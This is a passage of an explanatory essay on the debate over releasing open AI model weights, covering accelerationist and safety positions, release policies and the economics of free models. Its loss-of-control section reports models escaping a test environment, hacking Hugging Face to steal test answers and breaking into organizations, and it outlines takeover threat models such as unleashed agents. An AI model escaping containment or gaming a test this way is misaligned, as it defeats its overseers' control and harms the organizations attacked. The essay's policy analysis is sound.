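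Andreessen and Howard also disagreed about markets. Andreessen expected free competition to spread AI to everyone, because a company earns more by selling to the whole world than by keeping a product to itself. He thought only the government could create an AI cartel. Howard thought AI tends toward concentration even without government help. Google has more data than anyone else, makes its own chips and runs its own data centers, and each improvement brings it more users and more data. Howard therefore thought society would need open models as a counterweight even if licensing and other bad laws were blocked.

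Howard was still making this argument in June 2026, when AI systems were already helping to build their successors. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a thread in which Howard opposed slowing this process and said that people should "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". Howard added that a company that calls for a slowdown while it holds the best model should make sure its own staff cannot use that model.

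Verdon reached a similar conclusion without relying on Howard's premises. His general distrust of top-down control would extend to a licensing board even if it began with perfect information and good intentions. He returned to the theme in the "Doomers Power Centralization" segment of his interview with the physicist Steve Hsu (Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*) and in an April 2026 debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum (a16z, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026).

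Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, restated both arguments in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode posted on July 26 during that summer's dispute over open models. He defended open source as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few leading laboratories came to dominate the industry. Security falls under the defense argument, and competition under the monopoly argument. Innovation is a separate economic benefit that would count in favor of openness even if both other arguments failed.

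### George Hotz against Eliezer Yudkowsky

George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, was building computers on which people could train AI at home. Howard had cited his plan for a machine that would draw no more power than an electric car charger, so that its owner would not arouse suspicion. On August 15, 2023, Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on YouTube for 90 minutes. They argued about whether many AI systems in many hands would keep one another in check, which is an assumption behind the defense argument, but spent little time on open weights.

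Yudkowsky objected that a person with a modest AI of their own would have no protection against the most powerful systems, which he expected to cooperate with each other and not with humans. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons, and other AIs to suns, which no number of planets and moons could outweigh.

Hotz replied that humans fight wars against other humans, and asked why machines should all take the same side. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he wrote that they had found a precise disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate even when they play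 only once. Hotz was 99% sure that this was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proved that certain idealized programs can cooperate. Each reads the other's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. Hotz objected that practical AI systems could not prove such things about each other, and that nobody in a negotiation wants to hand over their source code. Other theorists have extended the proof to programs with limited computing time. But nobody has a good general way for one system to verify that the code it receives is the code the other is running, so Hotz's objection was the stronger argument about known methods. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligent systems would have a strong motive to find a solution and would be clever enough to do it.

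Hotz's case was much weaker on what would happen if he was right. He described AIs endlessly fighting each other, with humans fighting too. When the moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why this would save anyone, Hotz said that AIs looking for raw materials would go to easier places first, such as Jupiter, and that any danger to people would come slowly enough to be a problem for later generations. He has also suggested that people could play rival AIs off against each other, an idea that one commenter on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* thought could be true.

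Hotz was confident that the change would be slow because of a calculation about hardware. He estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations per second) and that all human brains together had 160,000. Machine computing power would have to double about sixteen times to catch up, which would take more than 60 years at his estimate of four years per doubling. But the calculation leaves out how well the hardware is used. In the debate, Hotz allowed that AIs might surpass people at every task within ten years, which is the date that matters for anyone deciding whether to publish a model.

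The two men were closer on monopoly than one would expect. Yudkowsky said he wanted international control of AI chips, and both agreed that a body with that power sounded terrifying. Yudkowsky accepted the danger of monopoly that Howard and Andreessen describe because he thought the alternative was extinction.

Andreessen and Howard could answer Yudkowsky differently from Hotz, by denying that AIs will have purposes of their own. Andreessen wrote that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". If he is right, the contest is only between people who own similar tools. Otherwise, spreading AI does little for the defenders, because the AIs themselves are the threat.

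### Guillaume Verdon against Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon in early 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. His main objection was that society needs limits on competition. He argued that people can trade, argue and compete in peace because a state with a monopoly on violence stops them from killing each other. Applied to AI, the objection is that decentralized competition gives good results only under rules that a central power enforces, so someone who values competition cannot reject all central power.

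Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* lists a segment on "Open source F16 designs", followed by one on offense and defense. The example is difficult for anyone who thinks publication is always better, because few people want every government to have the drawings for an American fighter jet. It also weakens the case for open weights more than it first appears to, because a country with the drawings would still need factories, engineers and years of work to build the plane, while a downloaded model is much closer to the finished product.

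According to the show's summary, Verdon replied by stressing how much growth and the ability to adapt matter, and warned that today's institutions pass too many laws and concentrate too much control. This only partly answers Leahy, because a person could accept it as a reason to expect regulators to do their job badly and still want a regulator for the few systems that could cause mass death.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and critic of e/acc, took extensive notes on the debate between Verdon and Leahy. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, he found that the two men's views of the world were surprisingly similar. He complained that Verdon kept moving between modest claims and much stronger ones, which made it hard to know which he was defending. Verdon briefly granted that he valued things other than growth for their own sake. This matters for the monopoly argument, because someone who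 values other things as well has to weigh central control against them case by case. Verdon later accused Leahy on Twitter of having called for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found that Leahy had been describing how the law works, though he thought Leahy's wording was a mistake.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The defense argument is easiest to accept if models are not very dangerous, while the monopoly argument matters most if they are extremely powerful. Andreessen used both arguments in one essay. He called AI a computer program like any other, and later wrote that it would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Jacobs accused him of changing his description of AI every couple of pages to suit his point.

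Howard's two futures show why an open model weak enough to be harmless may be too weak to check a monopoly. If AI stalls, open models do little harm, but by his own account people can also live with a monopoly over them. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, a monopoly is frightening, but a published model strong enough to challenge it is also a very powerful weapon for anyone who downloads it.

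One reply is that even very powerful models help defenders more than attackers, and Howard believed this. But the monopoly argument then depends on that claim. Anyone who uses the monopoly argument to support releasing the strongest models must first show that those models help defenders more, and there is the least evidence about this at that level of capability.

Another option is to accept open models that are somewhat weaker than the best closed system. Such models can still hold down prices, serve people whom a company has cut off, and let scientists test companies' claims about their products. They may do all this without being able to help with a biological weapon. This position is sensible and answers Andreessen's worry about a cartel without competition, but it does not address Howard's worry about groups that become "more powerful than any state", since a second-best model would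 hardly restrain them.

Zuckerberg's prediction that institutions with more computing power would prevail over small groups sharpens the conflict. If he is right, terrorists would be outmatched. But the companies people fear as monopolists also have the most computing power, so they would beat the public even if both had the same weights.

Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and wanted America to win outright. He also opposed any regulatory barriers to open source, although open source lets Chinese laboratories download whatever Americans publish. He didn't discuss how to reconcile these positions.

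Howard, more than Andreessen, admitted that openness is a gamble. He compared it to giving everyone an education and a vote, which he called "the risk of believing in the power and good of humanity and society". Part of his case is therefore a commitment that no study of misuse would overturn, just as few people would take away the vote because some voters use it badly. The comparison is limited, though, because one badly educated person or one bad voter can do only a little damage, while safety advocates mainly fear that one user of the most capable models could do a great deal.

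## The safety case against releasing the most capable models

Safety advocates who fear that one user of the most capable models could cause enormous, though unlikely, harm also argue that a release cannot be reversed. A company can withdraw a dangerous car or drug, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### The argument from irreversibility

Seger and colleagues made the fullest early statement of the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They wrote it in 2023, when no open model came near the best closed ones, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) recalls. With points that later writers added, the argument runs as follows:

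1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.
2. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, refuse a request, or make anyone install a repair.
3. Users can remove the safeguards, and can train the model to do harmful things that it could not do before.
4. Tests of the model as its developer built it therefore do not show the worst it could do after release.
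5. Some models, now or soon, will be able to help a small group kill a very large number of people or cripple services that a society depends on.
6. A developer who publishes such a model by mistake cannot undo the mistake, but one who holds back a harmless model by mistake can publish it later.

On this argument, developers should hold back any model with a real chance of giving such help until they have good evidence that publishing it is safe.

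Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, found no way to withdraw every copy of a published model or to ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Seger and colleagues noted that criminals have a particular reason to keep an old version, because an update would remove the flaw they are using.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But that developer could respond by changing the service or banning the customer, while the publisher of an open model has no comparable way to respond after release.

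The problem described in the fourth premise gets worse with time. People keep finding better tools and training methods to use with old models, so a model that looked safe at release may be more dangerous two years later. OpenAI tried to deal with part of this problem in 2025, before publishing its open model gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a much better test than questioning the model with its safeguards on, though it covers only the methods that OpenAI's staff knew about.

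The main dispute is over the fifth premise. Seger and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. The irreversibility of a release is no reason to withhold a harmless model, because nobody would want to recall it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model now would bring a benefit of 10, in any unit. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause a harm of 100. The developer could instead wait and run tests that reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting would reduce the benefit by 2 because people would get the model later.

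Releasing now is worth the benefit minus the expected harm, or 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5. If the developer waits, there is a 95% chance that tests show the model is safe, and the late release is worth 8. Otherwise, the developer never releases it, and nothing is gained or lost. So waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6.

So waiting is better, even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. But if waiting reduced the benefit by 6, waiting would be worth only 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, and the developer should release now. In general, waiting is better when *c* is less than *p*(*H* − *B*)/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the benefit lost by waiting, *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the harm and *B* is the benefit. Here that limit is about 4.7.

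| Invented case | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of harm, waiting costs 2 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 5% chance of harm, waiting costs 6 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1% chance of harm, waiting costs 2 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 5% chance of harm, waiting costs 2, tests reveal nothing | 5 | 3 |

At a 1% chance of harm, releasing now is better than waiting, so a person can accept the whole argument and still want developers to publish most models. Irreversibility matters because it keeps the harm at 100. If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had happened, releasing now would be worth 9.5 and there would be little reason to wait. A company that offers its model only as a hosted service is in roughly this position.

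The last row is awkward for safety advocates because waiting is valuable here only because the tests work, and the fourth premise is that tests miss a lot. If the tests caught a dangerous model only four times in ten, waiting would be worth about 4.8, slightly less than releasing at once. But advocates also favor waiting because it gives society time to prepare. If preparation halved the harm to 50, waiting would be worth 5.5 even if the tests revealed nothing.

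The example also assumes that a delay loses only some of the benefit. Howard would object that a few companies could use the delay to gain a lead that nobody could undo, so the harm from waiting could be permanent too. And if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime, waiting prevents much less harm. Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so the arithmetic cannot settle whether to publish a particular model, but it does show which facts would change the answer.

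### Misuse by people and loss of control over AI

Safety advocates worry about misuse, in which a person uses a model to carry out an attack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Open weights affect these two dangers differently.

Releasing weights directly increases the risk of misuse, because an attacker who has them avoids every check that the developer runs on its own servers. This is the main concern about weights in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry less about great powers, which have other ways to get strong models, than about terrorists and small hostile states. They think that publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction might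 be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. They therefore want AI companies to have security good enough to stop terrorists, but think it impractical to protect the weights from the best foreign spies.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways that people could lose control of AI. People could gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, automated AI research could move too fast for anyone to supervise, or one person could deliberately set loose a capable AI agent (a system that acts on its own) without safeguards. In 2023 someone instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they fear what a much stronger agent would do if told to "survive and spread". Only the third route depends much on who can get the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues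 propose nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors) against terrorism and unleashed agents, and rely on other measures against the other threats.

The clearest escapes so far have involved closed models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from August 2026, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had removed their safeguards for the test and did not notice the escape for several days. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that its own models had broken into three organizations. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these incidents, though a company that notices an escape can shut its own models down.

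In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the most urgent danger is AI that builds ever stronger AI, and that it comes from the leading laboratories. He argues that open models are not yet good enough to do this and smaller laboratories lack the computing power, so governments could stop frontier development without banning open weights. He works at a company that serves open models, which he discloses at the start.

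He is probably right about today's models, but open weights could matter more for loss of control later. Suppose researchers found a reliable way to keep powerful AI under control, but it worked only if whoever ran the model used it. A government could require five companies to use it but could not enforce that on everyone with a copy of the weights, and one careless or malicious person might be enough to cause a loss of control.

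Open weights also help people who study how to control AI by letting them examine a model's internal workings and retrain it as they like. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this benefit. Someone who fears loss of control much more than terrorism may therefore welcome releases that someone with the opposite priorities would oppose.

### Proposals for staged, delayed and tiered release

Seger and colleagues proposed that developers hold back the riskiest models "at least initially". They expected some of these models to become safe to publish as safety methods improved and society grew better able to withstand misuse. Until then, developers could give researchers and auditors controlled access. Seger and colleagues also wanted common standards for which parts of a model to publish, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licensing when the stakes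 were high enough.

The staged release that OpenAI used for GPT-2 works poorly for open weights because the developer cannot undo any stage. A small model's good record is also weak evidence about abilities that only the largest version has. Staging makes more sense if the developer first offers the full model as a hosted service, which it can still withdraw, then watches how people misuse it and publishes the weights later.

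A careful internal test such as OpenAI's would presumably not satisfy Bengio, because he did not want a company's chief executive to decide whether to publish its most capable models.

Some safety researchers have suggested borrowing "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and waits before publishing it. A developer would let defenders use a new model for a set period, perhaps through a hosted service, before publishing the weights. Fixing the period would prevent officials or competitors from delaying the release indefinitely. Like the defense argument, the idea works better against hacking than against biological threats, because a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

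Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered system in which developers release more capable models only under stricter conditions. They argued that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They suggested that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds, and pointed to the "safety case" developed at Britain's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a defined standard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in October 2026, also proposes matching access to a model's capability.

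For the highest-risk uses, Özcan and her co-authors thought developers might eventually give weights only to verified users. Meta tried something similar with the first LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week. Verification would need to be combined with strict security for every recipient or hardware that prevents copying, which would make it resemble hosted access.

Tiers have the advantage of allowing for mistakes in both directions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that publishing some models could enable serious misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

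Other proposals would let governments block releases. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that government safety reviews should cover open models and that dangerous models that fail should be banned. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but rejected a blanket ban on open weights.

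Many safety organizations have not joined any of these campaigns. In August 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most "have remained quietly neutral" and that he knew of none whose main work was opposing open weights. A few supported policies that would make open weights impossible, but they treated this as a side effect.

### What Dan Hendrycks has asked for

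Hendrycks does not oppose open weights, but he is easy to mistake for an opponent because in 2024 his group's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Critics said the bill would stop companies from publishing weights, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* agreed that it could discourage large open releases, even after amendments.

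Hendrycks's own proposals are narrower. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with colleagues, says that publishing weights "provides clear benefits" and that developers should weigh the advantages and disadvantages for each model instead of committing in advance to publish. It calls for an international agreement, modeled partly on the Biological Weapons Convention, against releasing the weights of any AI as capable as an expert virologist. It also calls for restrictions on open models with advanced hacking abilities. It favors liability over licensing, on the grounds that good safety practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

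Hendrycks also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which looks forward to "a balance of proprietary and open-weight model development" and sets out research problems whose solutions would make open models safer. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter warned that malicious users can strip safeguards from open models and that attackers generally have the advantage, but it did not ask for a ban.

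His red line could still apply to the best open models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in March 2025 that some leading systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind closed ones. The best open models have probably crossed the line by now if a high benchmark score is enough to make a model an "expert-level virologist", but they may not have if the phrase means an AI that can guide an amateur through real laboratory work. The proposal needs a test to tell the difference, and in an appendix the three suggested a trial of whether amateurs in a controlled setting can make powerful weapons with the AI's help.

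### The nuclear analogy

Hinton's remark about selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack and Elmore's phrase "irreversible proliferation" both liken weights to weapons. Critics reply that a model, unlike a bomb, has many uses, such as writing software, teaching mathematics and translating letters. They add that governments can guard uranium because it is scarce and hard to enrich, whereas anyone can copy a file. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to NTIA*, a submission to the US government's telecommunications agency, instead used encryption as a precedent. It argued that restricting open models would slow innovation without reducing the risk.

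The critics are right that models have many uses, so withholding a model gives up more benefit than withholding a bomb design. In the worked example, these uses raise the benefit of release and probably the loss from waiting. They don't reduce the harm, which depends on the worst thing the model can help someone do.

Copying strengthens the critics' case for control before release, because there is no way to collect the copies afterward. But it also weakens their case by making control much more fragile than it is for nuclear weapons. A country that cheats on a nuclear treaty still has to enrich its own uranium, and its neighbors gain nothing from its success, whereas one developer who publishes dangerous weights supplies everyone.

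Hendrycks and colleagues draw the nuclear analogy more carefully than most. They compare computer chips to uranium because chips are physical, hard to make and possible to count, while weights are closer to secret instructions for making a weapon. Khawam (2026) takes a similar view of the law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points before publication.

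Encryption is a good precedent for how hard it is to restrict something people can copy, but not for the danger of releasing the most capable models. It mainly protects the person who uses it, and people did not fear that one person could use it to start a pandemic.

Bengio has compared open release to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Critics reasonably replied that the US National Institutes of Health already publishes the smallpox genome. But an attacker with the genome would still need the equipment, materials and practical skill to make the virus. A capable model could supply some of that skill by answering questions and diagnosing failed experiments. So the smallpox example supports open release only if models add little to what an amateur can already do in a laboratory, which researchers can test.

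## Two accelerationist dissents: Dean Ball and Vitalik Buterin

Dean Ball and Vitalik Buterin both welcome fast technological progress but think other accelerationists have misjudged where it leads. Ball argues that free models will slow AI development by making it unprofitable. Buterin mostly likes open models, but he wants technologies that protect people to advance ahead of those that can hurt them.

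### Why Ball thinks open models slow AI down

Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan as a White House adviser and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. On July 17, 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones, he posted six observations about it on X, which onusoz (2026), a critic on the same site, reposted in full. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," Ball wrote, and he was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists were so excited about them.

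Ball argued that a company pays for an expensive training run because it expects to charge for the result while nobody else has anything as good. If a free model catches up within months, customers can switch, the company has to cut its prices, and the next run looks like a worse investment. He concluded that open weights "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centers and chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run costs $10 billion and the company sells the model for a year. After running costs, the model earns $1.5 billion a month until a free model of nearly equal quality appears, and $0.3 billion a month afterward. A lead that lasts all year earns $18 billion. A six-month lead earns $10.8 billion, so the company barely breaks even, and a four-month lead earns $8.4 billion, so the company loses money. Ball judged K3 about equal to the best public models of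 early 2026, which put it roughly four to six months behind.

The result depends heavily on what customers do after the free model arrives. If they kept paying $0.8 billion a month for the closed one, even a four-month lead would bring in $12.4 billion.

*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball clarified his claim when critics pressed him. He said that open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do, but slow the growth of what the best models can do. Neil Chilson, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that the claim holds only for someone who ignores how quickly people put AI to use. Krish Ray, a developer, suggested that distributing capable AI widely might be the most effective way to speed up progress. Ball accepted this in the short term but not the long term. Ball and Chilson hardly disagree about facts. An accelerationist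 who mainly wants small firms and poor countries to have good AI soon can accept Ball's economics and still favor open weights.

Ball's objection was not about safety. He thought K3 made the world slightly more dangerous and that he might be fine with open weights at that level, but he expected later models to do noticeable harm.

Governments cannot control open-weight models, and he also suspected that accelerationists like the "cloak of ungovernability" this puts over all of AI. He compared them to the hill peoples in James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*, a history of how they kept out of reach of the valley states in Southeast Asia. If he is right, his economic argument will not persuade accelerationists. Someone who wants AI beyond the reach of governments may accept slower progress at the frontier.

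Ball warned that if investors cannot recover the cost of frontier models, the state may end up providing AI as a free public service, which he called "full AI communism". He recalled that while he was in government, many accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at subsidized rates and give them away.

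### The replies to Ball and the spending figures

The quickest response to Ball was about his job at OpenAI. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand, and Ball answered "ok". The conflict of interest is real, but his claim is also awkward for an OpenAI employee to make because it implies that the company's returns are fragile. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described open models as the economic Achilles heel of the frontier laboratories and noted that Ball personally supports them. Latent Space (2026) reported that OpenAI signed the July letter in favor of open weights after rumors that it would not.

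Other critics argued from the history of software. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, pointed out that Linux copies many functions of Windows and macOS, yet Android and much of the cloud computing business run on it. Companies often give one product away because it raises demand for another they sell. The essay *Open-source communism* made a similar point about programming languages, which Google and Microsoft develop and give away without trouble raising capital.

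These examples show that free software and a rich industry can coexist. They are weaker evidence about training runs, because a programming language costs very little by comparison, and many companies can improve Linux a piece at a time. A new drug is a closer analogy. It may be extremely valuable, but few companies would pay for the clinical trials if competitors could copy it within months, which is why governments grant patents. Ball can therefore claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will end investment in it, although Stout argued that he cannot.

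Stout's reply to the warning about communism is better. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Open-source software is one, although private companies and volunteers supply most of it. Ball wrote that every open-weights advocate he had met eventually conceded that the state would provide AI, but Stout does not concede this. Public and private provision also mix more easily than Ball allowed, as the Swiss consortium's publicly funded model shows. But the private companies able to give away frontier models would be those rich enough from advertising, chips or cloud services to absorb the cost. That would do little to reassure Howard, who feared that Google's data and chips would concentrate AI in its hands.

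Open models do put pressure on prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3. Chizhik cites analyses that put Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of OpenRouter traffic in spring 2026, although OpenRouter's users are the developers most inclined to shop around. Cheap models also raise demand for computing. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3.

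Investors reacted in line with Ball's argument, at least briefly. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that K3 added to a sell-off in technology stocks, especially chip makers, and that the Nasdaq index fell 1.4% that Friday. The sell-off had begun before K3, so the model explains only part of the fall.

Spending did not fall after Ball's post. Three months later, in October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* listed the largest buyers' plans for the year: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the same four companies in 2025. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8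 billion.

These figures rule out the simplest version of Ball's claim, that good open models already stop companies from investing, but they are less useful for judging the version he defended. Companies plan data centers years ahead, so a fall in expected returns in July would barely affect spending by October. Much of the money also pays for serving models to customers, and a cloud company earns from that whether the weights are open or closed. Nobody knows how much companies would have spent if K3 had stayed closed. A better test would be whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their own models, cut their training budgets and blame free competitors.

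If Ball is right, people who want to slow AI down have a reason to support open weights. Jake Gold, a software engineer, drew this conclusion in September 2026, on the day Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing frontier development. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thought any other regulation would protect the large companies that helped to write it. But his law would exempt models kept for internal use, so a company could avoid publishing its best model by never selling it, and still use it to build the next one. Safety advocates who fear misuse would also oppose the law, since it would force companies to release the models these advocates most want withheld.

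### Buterin's d/acc

In November 2023 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to a manifesto in which Andreessen had called for faster technology and free markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology had made life far better and could do much more, but he disagreed with Andreessen about the future. He wrote that opponents of technology see a safe past and a dystopian future, while accelerationists see a dangerous past and a utopian future. He saw a dangerous past and several possible futures, some good and some bad. He therefore cared about the direction of technology as much as its speed, and he didn't expect companies to reach the good futures just by maximizing profit. He took comments on his draft from Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Andreessen's firm, and from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

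Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for several words. "Defensive" technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, encryption and secure software, make it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Differential" means developing these sooner than dangerous technologies instead of speeding everything up equally. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that no single authority should decide who is protected.

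Buterin's favorite models for this are Switzerland and the Southeast Asian hills. Ball treated the hills as a place to hide from government, but Buterin uses them to show that where the terrain makes conquest difficult, people can govern themselves without a strong ruler to protect them. He made a similar comparison in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism. He said that island powers that travel by sea tend to value freedom and trade, while people on the Mongolian steppe must conquer or be conquered. He thinks technology can make the world more like the island or more like the steppe.

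In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin imagined a disease five times worse than Covid that turns out to be "a non-issue" because people have open-source air monitoring and can update vaccine code at once. Bitcoinist quoted the passage as an example of community-driven defense. Buterin wants the equipment in place before an attack, which also addresses the timing problem in Howard's argument. But this works only if people build the equipment in time, so the example supports wide access to dangerous models much less today than it might in ten years.

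### Anarchy and totalitarianism

Buterin fears both anarchy, in which any small group can do catastrophic damage, and totalitarianism, in which one government, company or AI system controls everyone, perhaps after taking power to prevent anarchy. He thinks that preventing anarchy by having a strong authority watch everybody brings on totalitarianism, and that preventing totalitarianism by giving everyone the strongest tools brings on anarchy. He favors good defense instead, because people who can protect themselves have less need for an authority to protect them.

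He explained to 80,000 Hours why a small lead in AI could turn into total control. If every AI grows exponentially, existing ratios of power stay the same, but if growth speeds up, the leader pulls away. When capability doubles once a year, a laboratory with a three-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. When it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and when it doubles every month, eight times. So an open model that stays three months behind the best closed one may be a good substitute now and a poor one later.

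To test how much people fear an AI monopoly, Buterin ran nine Twitter polls in 2023. In each, respondents chose between letting a particular group control highly advanced AI alone and delaying the technology by a decade. Most chose the delay in all nine polls, unlike accelerationists who regard delay as the worst outcome, though his followers are not a random sample.

In the January 2025 essay, Buterin preferred to begin with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested building the ability to slow AI by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular authorization from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none, so that nobody could use the system to favor their friends. The limit would apply to large data centers running downloaded weights as well as to closed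 laboratories, which partly answers the objection that nobody can recall a release, but it would not affect a small model on a home computer.

Buterin also wants most technology to spread. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, noted in 2023 that he preferred "a security-focused open-source movement" to closed companies and venture funds. It also noted that enthusiasm for military technology among accelerationists repelled him. He thought it assumed that the strongest power would reliably be one of the good guys. In December 2025 he proposed that governments "mandate more diffusion", as CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reported. Among other things, he wanted people to be free to build products that plug into a company's existing ones.

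### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Buterin and Verdon spoke on a podcast that first aired on March 25, 2026 and that a16z, Andreessen's firm, reposted in April. Eddy Lazzarin of a16z and Shaw Walters, founder of the software company Eliza Labs, joined them. In its description of *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a16z crypto sums up the dispute as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

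Buterin said that he did not oppose artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all tasks, but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. Coinlive reports that he considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, and that he doubted whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. That doubt partly supports Verdon's case, since preferring a later date matters little if nobody can steer progress.

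Buterin and Verdon both oppose a monopoly over AI, and they spent nearly twenty minutes of their conversation on open source, open hardware and models that people run on their own machines. They disagree about what else is needed. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, which summarizes the exchange without quoting it, presents open-source tools as one of several protections that Buterin wants to build deliberately, along with encryption and decentralized infrastructure. According to the article, Verdon trusts broad, competitive progress to spread power by itself and worries that slowing down to build safeguards would let less scrupulous actors pull ahead. The article adds that frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies can afford, and that publishing software does not change who owns them, which is a problem for both positions.

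Verdon's position is hard to reconcile with Buterin's point about accelerating growth. If the leader's advantage widens as growth accelerates, faster progress concentrates power unless the leader's gains keep spreading to the others. Open weights could spread them, but only if the leader publishes its weights or the others can keep copying its work.

### Buterin against a closed race by the good side

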